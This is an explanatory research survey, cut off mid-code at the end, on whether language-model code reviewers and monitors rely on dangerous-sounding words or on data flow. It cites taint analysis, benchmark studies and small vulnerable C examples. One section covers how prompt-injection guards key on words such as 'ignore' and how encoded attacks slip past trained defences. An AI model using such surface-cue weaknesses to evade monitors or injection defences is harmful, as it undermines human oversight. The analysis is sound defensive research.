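# Do language model code reviewers judge by dangerous-looking words or by data flow?

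## What it means to judge code by its words or by its data flow

Code review means reading source code to find mistakes before they reach users. Software teams now give part of this work to large language models. The model reads a function, a proposed change or a whole project and judges whether the code is vulnerable (an outsider could exploit it) or malicious (its author meant it to do harm). A model in this role is called a *reviewer*, or a *monitor* if it watches another AI system's work.

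A reviewer can reach its verdict by reacting to *lexical cues*, which are function names, keywords or identifiers that suggest danger or safety whatever the code actually does. For example, `strcpy` in C, `eval` in Python and the keyword `unsafe` in Rust suggest danger, while `sanitize_input` suggests safety. A reviewer can also follow the data flow, working out where data comes from, what happens to it on the way and where it ends up. The two methods lead to the same verdict on most code, so it is hard to tell much from an ordinary accuracy figure about which one a reviewer used.

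### How a taint analysis reaches a verdict

Security engineers used taint analysis to trace data automatically long before anyone asked a language model to do it. Tools for taint analysis, such as the code scanner Semgrep, share a few terms. A *source* is a point where data an attacker can control enters the program, such as a web form or a network connection. A *sink* is an operation that does harm if that data reaches it unchecked. A *sanitizer* is a check or transformation that makes data safe for a particular sink. For example, escaping text for display on a web page does not make it safe inside a shell command. Data is *tainted* if it comes from a source and has not yet been sanitized.

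Here are five lines of Python, using function names from Semgrep's documentation:

```python
1  name     = get_user_input()
2  greeting = "Hello, " + name
3  safe     = sanitize_input(greeting)
4  html_output(safe)
5  html_output(greeting)
```

The analysis starts at line 1, where `get_user_input` is a source, so `name` is tainted. Line 2 builds a new string containing the attacker's text, and the taint spreads to `greeting`. Plain data-flow analysis would miss this step because it follows a value only while it stays the same. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for its CodeQL analyser, gives the example `y = x + 1`, where plain analysis drops `y` but taint tracking keeps it because it derives from `x`. Line 3 passes the string through a sanitizer, so the result, `safe`, is clean, but `greeting` is still tainted. Line 4 passes `safe` to the sink `html_output`, and the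 analysis reports nothing. Line 5 passes `greeting` to the same sink, and the analysis reports a finding along with the route from `get_user_input` through `name` and `greeting` to `html_output`.

Lines 4 and 5 call the same function, but only one of them is safe. A reader who judged by names might also see `sanitize_input` just above line 5 and assume that line is safe.

In real programs, the route from source to sink often crosses functions and files. GitHub lists several reasons why nobody can compute it exactly: the source code of library functions may be missing, some calls have no fixed target until the program runs, and two pointers may refer to the same memory, so that a write through one changes the value read through the other. A tool's output is therefore an estimate of the flow. Whether the code is vulnerable depends on how the program behaves, even if a tool traces that behaviour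 incorrectly.

*Reachability* is whether some execution of the program gets to a given line. A route from source to sink is harmless if no execution takes it.

### One copy, four versions

The cleanest way to pull words and flow apart is to vary each while holding the other fixed. All four of these C fragments copy text into a buffer of 24 bytes:

```c
/* A */  char buf[24];  char *s = read_line(sock);
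         strcpy(buf, s);

/* B */  char buf[24];  char *s = read_line(sock);
         for (int i = 0; (buf[i] = s[i]) != '\0'; i++) ;

/* C */  char buf[24];  char *s = "guest";
         strcpy(buf, s);

/* D */  char buf[24];  char *s = "guest";
         for (int i = 0; (buf[i] = s[i]) != '\0'; i++) ;
```

Suppose `read_line` returns a line of any length received over a network connection, ending with the zero byte that ends every C string. The loop in B and D does the same job as `strcpy`, copying one byte at a time until it has copied the zero. Neither checks the size of `buf`. If the sender supplies 200 characters, A and B write far past the end of the buffer into neighbouring memory. This is the classic buffer overflow, which attackers can often use to run their own code, according to MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In C and D the text is always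 `guest`, which takes six bytes with its closing zero, and an attacker can't make it longer.

| Version | Copied by | Text comes from | Vulnerable? | Verdict by words | Verdict by flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `strcpy` | network | yes | flag | flag |
| B | loop | network | yes | clear | flag |
| C | `strcpy` | constant | no | flag | clear |
| D | loop | constant | no | clear | clear |

The reviewer that judges by words is right half the time. It misses the vulnerability in B and raises a false alarm on C. Such reviewers exist, and some are only a few lines long. Semgrep's *insecure-use-string-copy-fn* rule, for example, flags every call to `strcpy` or `strncpy`, whatever the data. On a benchmark with only versions A and D, the reviewer that judges by words and the one that judges by data flow would both score 100%, so their scores would not distinguish them.

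Here the origin of the text determines whether each version is safe, because none of the four checks the text's length. Adding `if (strlen(s) < sizeof(buf))` before the copy would make A and B safe too, since the check acts as a sanitizer. MITRE's *CWE-676* classes `strcpy` as only "potentially dangerous" because it does not overflow when the destination is larger than the source, though programmers misuse it so often that some teams ban it outright. The older function `gets`, by contrast, reads a line of any length from the program's standard input into a buffer without checking the size. That single call contains both the source and the unchecked write, so a reviewer can judge the data flow almost from the name alone.

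### Constants, dead code and a sound unsafe block

The same difference appears with Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code. This is disastrous if an attacker wrote the string but harmless in `eval("1 + 2")`. Astral's linter rule *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)* checks for any use of the function. Semgrep's *eval-detected* rule exempts constant strings, and its test cases include a constant that first passes through a variable. However, it still flags a string that the program builds from two constants, even though an attacker controls neither. The Semgrep rule therefore relies partly on words and partly on data flow, and quite possibly some language models do too.

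Dead code is awkward for both methods:

```c
char buf[24];
if (sizeof(buf) < 8)
    strcpy(buf, read_line(sock));
```

The buffer has 24 bytes, the condition is never true, and the copy never runs. A reviewer going by words flags the line. So does a taint analysis that ignores conditions, because on paper there is a perfectly good route from the network to the sink. Only reachability clears it. In practice engineers often ask the coarser question of whether anything calls the vulnerable function at all, and *What's in a Package?* (2024), a study of Java libraries, points out that the call graphs behind the answer can err in both directions: they can contain calls that no run makes and miss calls whose target the program picks at run time. (A careful colleague might still want the dead line gone, in case somebody shrinks the buffer next year. That is a sensible request, but it is a different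 question from whether the code is vulnerable today.)

In Rust, the compiler checks memory safety except for certain operations that the programmer must wrap in the keyword `unsafe`. This function, adapted from Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, returns one byte of an array:

```rust
fn byte_at(data: &[u8], i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
    if i < data.len() {
        Some(unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(i) })
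    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

The call `get_unchecked` reads memory without checking the index, but the line above has already checked it. The function is *sound*, which means that no ordinary Rust code can call it in a way that causes undefined behaviour (after which the program may do anything). If the check used `<=` instead of `<`, an index equal to the length would pass, and the function would read one byte past the end. The `unsafe` block is identical in both versions, so a reviewer that reacts only to the keyword will give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. To tell them apart, a reviewer must connect the bounds check to the operation it protects. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work which argues that language models fail at this kind of reasoning.

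### Why a word can still be honest evidence

Noticing `strcpy` is still reasonable, because code that misuses a dangerous operation has to contain it, and experienced human reviewers search for such operations by name. *VulDeePecker* (2018), an early deep-learning detector, relied on a list of C and C++ library calls that a commercial scanner associated with vulnerabilities. The list includes `strcpy` and `memcpy`, but also `strlen`, which writes nothing. It is a sensible guide to where to start looking.

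In Rust, the keyword `unsafe` is common in harmless code, yet it points to where trouble tends to be. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) reports that 21,506 of the 103,516 packages on the public Rust registry used `unsafe`, about one in five, and that misuse of unsafe functions in the standard library caused 86.73% of the catalogued vulnerabilities it classified. The edition of the Rust textbook that includes Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* says that memory-safety errors must lie within an `unsafe` block. In the `<=` version of `byte_at`, the bad read is inside the block, but the bad comparison, which is what someone has to fix, is outside it.

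The evidence for Java does not show that vulnerable functions call security-sensitive library functions more often than other functions do. *What's in a Package?* reports that in 50.8% of the package versions it examined, the vulnerable function directly called at least one of 227 such library functions, but there is no matching figure for functions without vulnerabilities. The paper claims only that these calls may signal elevated risk, depending on context.

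*On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) compared how often malicious and apparently benign packages use installation hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone installs a package. On npm, the JavaScript registry, 81% of malicious packages used them, against 2% of the packages that the detector passed as benign. On PyPI, the Python registry, it was 58% against 1%. The malicious samples were small (38 and 20 packages), so the ratios are rough. If the npm figures are accurate and one package in 1,000 is malicious, finding a hook multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by 81/2, or about 40. This raises the probability from 0.1% to roughly 4%, which is a strong reason to inspect the package but far from enough to conclude that it is malicious.

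So the question is how much weight the word should keep once the reviewer has looked. If the flow is fully visible, the answer is none:

P(vulnerable | flow, word) = P(vulnerable | flow)

In the four-version example, anyone who knows that the text is the constant `guest` learns nothing more from seeing `strcpy`. This stops being true when part of the flow is hidden. MITRE gives the example of a C function that receives a string from its caller and copies it with `strcpy` into a 24-byte buffer. Whether this is exploitable depends on whether an attacker can influence the string, which a reviewer can't tell from the function alone. A reviewer that flags the function because `strcpy` is known to be risky is making a reasonable guess, so the flag is poor evidence of shallow reading. Better evidence comes from code that shows the whole data flow, tests that pair a vulnerable function with its fixed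 version, and experiments that vary the words and the flow independently to measure the effect of each.

### The kinds of reviewer

How much of the data flow is visible depends heavily on the kind of reviewer, so results for one kind may not apply to another.

*Fine-tuned classifiers* are mostly small models such as CodeBERT. Researchers train them further on labelled functions so that they can label new ones. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists Devign and Big-Vul among the datasets used. The training labels usually come without reasons, so a model can lower its training error by using any feature that predicts the label. That includes a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the label in the data but does not make the code vulnerable. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language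 Models*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 227 studies, 156 of which asked only for a yes-or-no verdict. They caution that a model given only the text of the code may miss the data flow, so some systems add data-flow graphs to the input.

*General models shown one function* are chat models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, prompted without special training. They may be far more capable than the classifiers, but they also can't see the code that calls the function. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and Baía, 2026) tested four such models on 509 known vulnerabilities, showing them the function alone, with its callers, or with the functions it calls.

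*Agents that read a repository* can open files, search for callers and follow the data themselves. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) evaluated Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and IRIS, a system in which a language model infers a project's own sources and sinks. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) notes that researchers use language models both to detect vulnerabilities directly and to name sources and sinks for a conventional taint analysis. When a conventional program does the tracing, as in systems like IRIS, a good result is weak evidence that the model could have traced the data alone.

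*Pull-request reviewers* judge a proposed change to a project. They typically see the added and removed lines, some surrounding code, and a title and description written by whoever wants the change accepted. They therefore read a good deal of persuasive wording that has no effect on what the program does. A monitor checking an AI system's code contributions is often in the same position.

*Package scanners* look for malice in whole packages on registries such as npm and PyPI. Here, "source" also includes secrets on the victim's machine, not just attacker-controlled input, because the typical harm is that private data leaves the machine. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report false positive rates of 15–30% for existing PyPI scanners and attribute them to simple syntactic rules that cannot separate legitimate from malicious uses of the same call. They compare two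 pieces of code that both make a web request and encode data in base64, a common text format. One fetches an image from a server on the same machine, while the other reads the system's password file and sends it to an outside address.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, tested whether a model detects malicious packages better when its input follows the data flow. They kept the model fixed (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B) and changed only its input. It classified 75.41% of packages correctly from code split into 500-token pieces, 75.65% from extracts that followed the order of execution back from sensitive calls, and 87.04% from extracts that followed data from source to sink. These figures cover only the 2,537 packages, out of more than 7,000, that the taint analysis could handle. The extracts were empty for packages that disguise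 their code or generate it while running, which are presumably the ones a competent attacker would write.

One view is that reviewers respond mostly to words and other surface features that accompany vulnerable code, so their verdicts change when the wording changes but not when only the data flow does. The opposing view is that capable reviewers trace attacker-controlled data to the point where it does harm, and rely on wording mainly when they can't determine the data flow from the code they are given.

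## The case that reviewers rely on surface features

Supporters of the first view can argue that training seldom requires a model to trace data, because features that are easier to learn (a word, the length of a function, the kind of job it does) already predict most of the labels. This argument doesn't require them to show that models are unable to trace data.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

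A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to lower its *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. Suppose half the functions in a training set are vulnerable, and `strcpy` appears in 60% of the vulnerable ones and 20% of the safe ones. A model that has learned nothing can do no better than predict a 50% chance of vulnerability for every function, which gives an average log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it learns only the word, it can predict 75% for functions that contain `strcpy` and 33% for the rest. Its loss falls to 0.61, and it classifies 70% of the functions correctly. Following the data flow could bring the loss close to zero, but the model would have to find the source, track the value and recognise a missing check before its loss fell at all, whereas learning the word lowers the loss immediately.

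Researchers call this reliance on surface features *shortcut learning*. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that it also occurs in models trained to resist prompt injection, which is text with instructions meant to hijack the model that reads it.

The argument shows that the shortcut is easy to learn, but training doesn't necessarily stop there. A model can still reduce the remaining loss of 0.61 by learning the data flow, provided that the flow is visible in the training examples and the labels are correct. The most popular datasets often meet neither condition.

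Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul, which contain mostly C code. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the patches behind them and confirmed only 151 of the 300 as vulnerable. All 151 confirmations required information from outside the function. One function, for example, divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but its callers might already rule out zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the team could invent a calling context that would make the function vulnerable. A model trained on such functions alone can learn to detect the part of a data flow inside the function, such as a missing check, but it has no access to the part outside, which determines the label.

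### Scores from word counts alone

The same team then trained a simple classifier, an ensemble of small decision trees, on nothing but how often each word occurs in a function. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that the dataset labels vulnerable) and recall (the share of functions labelled vulnerable that the classifier flags):

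F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on how common vulnerable functions are. A reviewer that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of functions labelled vulnerable, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The table includes that figure for comparison.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | F1, flagging everything | F1, word counts | F1, best model |
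|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On Big-Vul, word counts score within 0.10 of the best model, even though they ignore word order and so can't record that a value moved from one place to another.

Label errors make that best score look even worse. The researchers checked 100 Big-Vul functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 39 really were. If that sample is representative, a perfect detector would flag about 39% of the functions with that label, and its F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.39 / 1.39, or about 0.56. A model that scores 0.96 must therefore be predicting something other than vulnerability. It is probably often predicting whether a security patch touched the function, since nearly half the wrong labels in the sample belonged to functions that developers had changed only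 to work with a fix elsewhere.

For Devign, accuracy is a more useful measure than F1, because flagging everything gets a higher F1 than the word counts do. Answering "safe" every time would give 52% accuracy, while word counts reach 63% and the best model 68%. Word counts therefore recover roughly 70% of the best model's advantage over a constant answer.

The results on DiverseVul count against at least the crudest form of this position. A classifier given only word counts does hardly better than flagging everything, while the best model, CodeT5 Small, reaches 0.48. CodeT5 Small must be using something that this classifier could not get from word counts, which might be data flow but might equally be word order or the shape of the code. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer exploitable features, and say that this is not definitive proof. They also grant that they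 have shown only that a classifier can score well on the other two datasets without detecting vulnerabilities, not that the published models do so.

### Which words trained detectors respond to

An experiment in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) comes closer to proving that detectors rely on surface features. The researchers ranked the library calls in the training data by how often they occurred in vulnerable and in safe functions. They then inserted calls typical of safe functions into vulnerable ones, and vice versa, in blocks of five. The blocks were dead code, so they didn't change what the programs did. The detectors' F1 fell severely, much more than when the researchers inserted random dead code, and it fell further as they added more calls in more places. The comparison with random dead code rules out the explanation that any added code would have confused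 the models equally.

The inserted calls were chosen for their association with a label, though, not because they look dangerous, and an older study suggests that these two properties are quite different. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, used explanation tools to find the ten lines that contributed most to each verdict of seven small detectors. The word `error` was 2.79 times as common in those lines as in the functions overall. The ratio was 1.52 for `alloc`, 1.39 for `memset`, and only 1.21 for `memcpy`, which a security engineer would probably look at first. So these detectors responded to wording, but more to `error` than to `memcpy`.

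In one case, a detector called LineVul correctly flagged a memory leak, although the ten lines did not include the one that allocated the memory. They did include an `if` statement right next to the fix. Some models also gave correct verdicts on functions so long that the input limit had cut off the faulty code. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation tools are imperfect, but a model can't have reached a correct verdict by tracing a flaw that was missing from its input.

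### Scores from counting loops and variables

Surface features can include measurements of a function's syntax as well as words. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) reduced each function to 23 such measurements, including the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops, and counts of `goto` statements, pointer dereferences and heap allocations. None of them records where a value came from. The team trained a classifier on these measurements for ten minutes and compared it with five language models they had fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities. They tested on PrimeVul, a dataset of about 224,500 C and C++ functions with cleaner labels than earlier datasets.

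| Reviewer | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder (125 million parameters) | 20.7 |
| 23 code metrics | 20.3 |
| PDBERT (125 million) | 19.5 |
| CodeGen 2.5 (7 billion) | 18.6 |
| LineVul (125 million) | 18.5 |
| StarCoder 2 (7 billion) | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

The gap between UniXcoder and the metrics is well within the variation between training runs. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the F1 that all 23 metrics gave together.

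Two reviewers can get the same score by different methods, especially when both scores are low. Weissberg and colleagues therefore set four conditions that should all hold if the models rely on the same kind of information as the metrics:

1. *The models have the information.* A linear regression on the layer just before the verdict recovers most of the metrics. For the number of nodes in the syntax tree, it explains 91% of the variance in UniXcoder.
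2. *The metrics add nothing new.* The team fed the 23 numbers into each model alongside its own internal representation and retrained the final classifier. F1 changed by less than 0.14 percentage points on average.
3. *Verdicts correlate with the metrics.* They do, and most strongly for the metrics that are easiest to recover from the model.
4. *Changing the metrics changes the verdict.*

A reviewer that traced data flow perfectly could meet the first three conditions. It could presumably determine a function's length already, so being given the length would not help it, and its verdicts would correlate with length if longer functions contain more vulnerabilities. The case that reviewers rely on surface features therefore depends mostly on the fourth condition.

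To test it, the researchers went to the projects' own histories and retrieved the versions of each function just before and just after the one in the dataset. This gave them realistic edits instead of artificial ones. For each edit they recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and the changes in the 23 metrics. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts Δy from the metric changes. If Δs is the regression's prediction, the share of the variation that it explains is

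R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)²

An R² of 1 would mean that the metric changes fully account for the changes in prediction, and 0 that they predict those changes no better than the average change does. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul. It was close to zero for the two 7-billion-parameter models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

Weissberg and colleagues describe the first three figures as a causal dependence, which is a little strong because real commits change the metrics and the code's behaviour together. For example, adding the check `if (strlen(s) < sizeof(buf))` before a copy removes a buffer overflow, but it also adds an `if` without an `else` and several nodes to the syntax tree. A model that understood the check and a model that counted `if` statements might both change their predictions, and the regression could attribute the change to the metrics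 in either case. The researchers accept that such a hidden variable would make them overestimate the metrics' influence. But a linear regression also misses any more complicated relationship, which would make them underestimate it.

The null result for the larger models matters more for this question because modern reviewers are larger still. The researchers suggest that these models either analyse code in a more sophisticated way or use simple features that are not among the 23. They prefer the second explanation because more sophisticated analysis should produce better scores, and both models scored below the metrics.

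That inference works only if the benchmark rewards better analysis. When the deciding information lies outside the function, a model that traces all the code it is given may still lack what it needs to classify the function correctly. The researchers say that metrics do well partly because this context is missing. The larger models' predictions may also have changed in ways a linear regression can't capture. The near-zero R² is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the finding that metrics drive predictions holds only for the three small models.

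### Vulnerable functions against their own fixes

A model that has learned what kind of function tends to be vulnerable should do well when the safe examples are unrelated functions and badly when they are patched versions of the vulnerable ones. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction with TrapEval, which uses two datasets containing the same vulnerable functions. The safe examples are patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions from the same projects' commits in the other. Any difference between a model's results on the two must come from the safe examples.

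They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version of each was trained to give only a verdict. Another was trained to write out its reasoning first, using explanations that a stronger model wrote when given the correct label.

Models trained on unrelated safe functions to give only a verdict looked good on more of the same. They flagged 80–85% of the vulnerable functions and 22–30% of the safe ones. Then the researchers gave them patched functions as the safe examples:

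| Model | Verdict only: vulnerable flagged | Verdict only: patched flagged | With reasoning: vulnerable flagged | With reasoning: patched flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4% | 94.8% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

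Without reasoning, the models flagged nearly every patched function. They had learned to recognise the kind of function that receives security patches, and the patch changed how often they flagged it by only two or three percentage points. Some pairs of unpatched and patched functions are impossible for any reviewer to tell apart correctly, because the label is wrong or the relevant context is missing. But the researchers estimated that label accuracy in their source datasets was above 50%, so wrong labels alone can't explain a gap that small.

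With explicit reasoning, the models had a much lower *flag rate*, the share of all code samples that a reviewer calls vulnerable, but were only slightly better at telling a flaw from its fix. False alarms on patched code fell from about 95% to between 40% and 65%, and the share of vulnerable functions caught fell by almost as much. The gap between the two rates widened only from 2–3 percentage points to 3–6. (The DeepSeek-LLM figures with reasoning are almost identical to those for the same model after different training, so its gap, which is the widest, may reflect a copying error.)

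Huang and colleagues also applied seven rewrites that change a program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming parameters, adding comments and inserting unreachable code. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the models without reasoning and by at most slightly more than 1 point for those with it. The drop for the models without reasoning is real, but it is small enough to show that most of what they had learned did not depend on the names of the function and its parameters. The rewrites did not change the names of library calls.

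In the last test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the models do better when a patch changes more text. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, a score that combines overlapping text, syntax and data flow. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, F1 rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. Across individual pairs the correlation was tiny, between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five models, though statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the models rely on surface features, because a one-character fix is harder for anybody to spot, including a person who follows the data flow. With reasoning the correlation disappeared, but Huang and colleagues warn that those models scored so low throughout that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

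If the shortcut comes from the training data, different data should weaken it. Training on patched pairs widened the gap for the verdict-only models to between 5 and 11 points, which is still poor. *VISION* (2025) reports a much larger effect from training on equal numbers of original functions and minimally edited versions with the opposite label. Its detector judged both versions correctly in 95.8% of test pairs. This result is less convincing if the same editing procedure produced the training and test pairs, because the edits may leave traces that a model can learn. Earlier work cited by Risse and colleagues similarly found that training on meaning-preserving rewrites made detectors robust only to the particular rewrites used.

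### Trigger words in prompt-injection defences

Some of the clearest evidence that a single word can determine a verdict comes from detectors that inspect prompts instead of code. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that guard models, which screen text for prompt injection, had learned to link words such as "ignore" directly to the verdict "malicious". Two leading guard models rejected a harmless sentence because it contained that word. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) uses only harmless test inputs and varies only whether they contain strings associated with attacks. The same design would suit tests of code reviewers.

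Li and Zhao tested models trained to resist injection. They collected 61 pieces of harmless technical documentation containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation in development environments". Before this training, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B refused none of them. After training with either of two published defences, the models refused between 25% and 71%. Training also reduced the share of real attacks that Llama-3-8B refused, from 83% to 37% with one defence and to 27% with the other. These attacks avoided obvious trigger words, for example by encoding the instructions. A word-based shortcut would produce this combination of false alarms on harmless text and misses on disguised attacks.

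Some defences rarely make this mistake. Meta SecAlign, a defence trained by Meta, refused 0.2% of harmless inputs, though the test set was probably different, since even one refusal among 61 documents would be 1.6%. Newer guards vary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing one, two or three trigger words. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms.

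These results make the mechanism more credible because they show that training on attack labels made models sensitive to particular words, but they don't measure code review. A prompt has no data flow to trace from source to sink, so a guard that ignores the trigger word has to learn something quite different from what a code reviewer would.

### How far the evidence reaches general models

Almost all the direct evidence about code comes from models fine-tuned on labelled functions. The word-count result describes the datasets, and the results on inserted library calls and highlighted lines come from small detectors. The metric changes had a measurable effect only on models of 125 million parameters, and TrapEval fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Software teams now mostly use much larger general models, which did not learn to review code from these labels.

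The loss argument is weaker for general models. A general model was trained on a great deal of text that calls `strcpy` dangerous, so it certainly had the chance to learn the association. But it was also trained on explanations of when and why the function is dangerous, and no training set of vulnerable and safe functions rewarded it for relying on the word alone.

GPT-4o scored 5.3, against 4.4 for random guessing, so a general model from 2024 was very poor at judging isolated functions. This score is sometimes taken as evidence that reviewers rely on surface features, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o relied on the same features as the classifiers. If it had used them as well as they did, it would have scored about 20. Weissberg and colleagues did not test their four conditions on GPT-4o.

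In TrapEval, before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B in its built-in reasoning mode flagged 28.2% of the vulnerable functions and 24.8% of the patched ones. The gap is again about three points, so fine-tuning did not cause the model's inability to tell a flaw from its fix. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models are unlikely to escape the problem, but they tested none, and the study they cite tested larger general models only for their scores. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier results on PrimeVul in which large general models also rarely judged both versions of a pair correctly. The chat models in SecLLMHolmes, another benchmark, gave unstable answers and faulty reasoning.

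Studies of general models have mostly documented failures to follow a program's flow, which do not by themselves show that the models rely on dangerous-looking words. When TrapEval's reasoning models raised false alarms, for instance, a language model that graded their explanations often attributed the errors to misread control flow or a misunderstanding of what a library function does. Those two causes accounted for half of Qwen2.5-Coder's false alarms on patched code. A model can make both mistakes while trying to trace the program, although its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the verdict.

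The same ambiguity appears with agents that can open a whole repository. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* calls their data-flow reasoning "shallow and incomplete". It also reports that they typically begin by searching for sources and then analyse the code from there, which is how a taint analysis starts. When they lose track of the data flow, a familiar function name may well decide the verdict, but testing this would require changing the name while keeping the data flow the same.

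## The case that reviewers follow data flow

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models that saw one function at a time. Defenders of the data-flow view can accept nearly all of it, because their claim is about large models that can reason at length, read the functions that call the code under review and use analysis tools. They argue that these models do track data from source to sink. They also argue that a test that withholds the callers mostly measures how well a model guesses about code it can't see.

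### Identical code with opposite labels

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the PrimeVul dataset contains two identical copies of `gen_assignment`, a function from the mruby language project, with one labeled "safe" and the other "vulnerable". The first was labeled "safe" because developers had just fixed a vulnerability in it, and the second was labeled "vulnerable" because the same code still had another vulnerability. Any reviewer that gives identical code identical verdicts must therefore be marked wrong on one of them, whatever method it uses.

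Wang and Huang found ten pairs of entries in PrimeVul's paired test set that conflict in roughly this way and whose code is at least 75% similar. Ten is too few to explain the poor scores on a set of 435 pairs. Missing context probably matters much more, since all 151 vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues confirmed depended on information outside the function. A fairer test would give the model a suspected route through the program and ask whether an attacker could use it.

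### Telling real flows from false alarms

Conventional taint analysers produce plenty of suspected routes, because their designers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a vulnerability. This fragment is adapted from the OWASP Java Benchmark, a public collection of small test programs:

```java
values.add("safe");
values.add(param);         // text from a web request
values.add("moresafe");
values.remove(0);
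String bar = values.get(1);
String sql = "INSERT INTO users VALUES ('foo','" + bar + "')";
```

After the removal, the list holds `param` and `moresafe`, in that order. Counting starts at 0, so `get(1)` returns the constant `moresafe`, and the query is safe. CodeQL still reports a possible injection because it doesn't track which position in the list holds the tainted text. If the code called `get(0)`, the report would be correct. The two versions differ by one digit, and a reviewer can only tell which is safe by working out what the list contains.

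In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) use a language model to decide whether CodeQL alerts are real. CodeQL scans the project and gives each alert an ordered trace from source to sink. ZeroFalse shows the model this trace and the code along it, including the calls where data passes from one method to another. It also provides 10 to 20 rules for the type of weakness in question, which list risky patterns, safe idioms and operations that people often mistake for sanitizers.

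The model therefore doesn't search for vulnerabilities and can't find any that CodeQL missed. The F1 scores measure how well it spots false alarms. Recall is the share of false alarms that it dismisses, and precision is the share of its dismissals that are correct. Grok 4 had the best F1 score on the OWASP benchmark, 0.912, and GPT-5 had the best on OpenVuln, 0.955. OpenVuln consists of 58 CodeQL alerts from seven real Java projects, and 35 of the alerts are false. GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the false alerts and none of the 23 correct ones.

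The researchers also tried a simpler prompt without the trace or the rules. The last row of this table gives the F1 score for dismissing every alert.

| Model | OWASP, simple prompt | OWASP, full prompt | OpenVuln, simple prompt | OpenVuln, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.811 | 0.621 | 0.955 |
| Grok 4 | 0.830 | 0.912 | 0.655 | 0.923 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.523 | 0.904 |
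| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.895 | 0.791 | 0.458 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.892 | 0.910 | 0.615 | 0.372 |
| Dismissing everything | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

The OWASP programs are short, so the simple prompt included the whole file. Most models did well with it, which suggests that they could follow the values themselves and see where CodeQL had gone wrong. But the original program above has the comment "get the last 'safe' value" beside `get(1)`, and a model that reads it doesn't need to follow the list. Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that comments and descriptive variable names make such benchmarks unrealistic.

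On OpenVuln, the simple prompt showed only five lines on either side of each step, and nine of the ten models scored worse than if they had dismissed every alert. The full prompt made a large difference for most of them, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the trace and the rules. The set is also less varied than its size suggests, because 29 of the 35 false alarms come from two projects in which none of the alerts were real. Keycloak alone accounts for 19 of them, so a model that recognised one harmless pattern there would score much better.

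### Checks that don't always apply

A trace shows that data can get from source to sink, but a check along the way may make it harmless. Deciding whether the check works is often the hard part, as in this C function:

```c
unsigned limit_index(int strict, unsigned i) {
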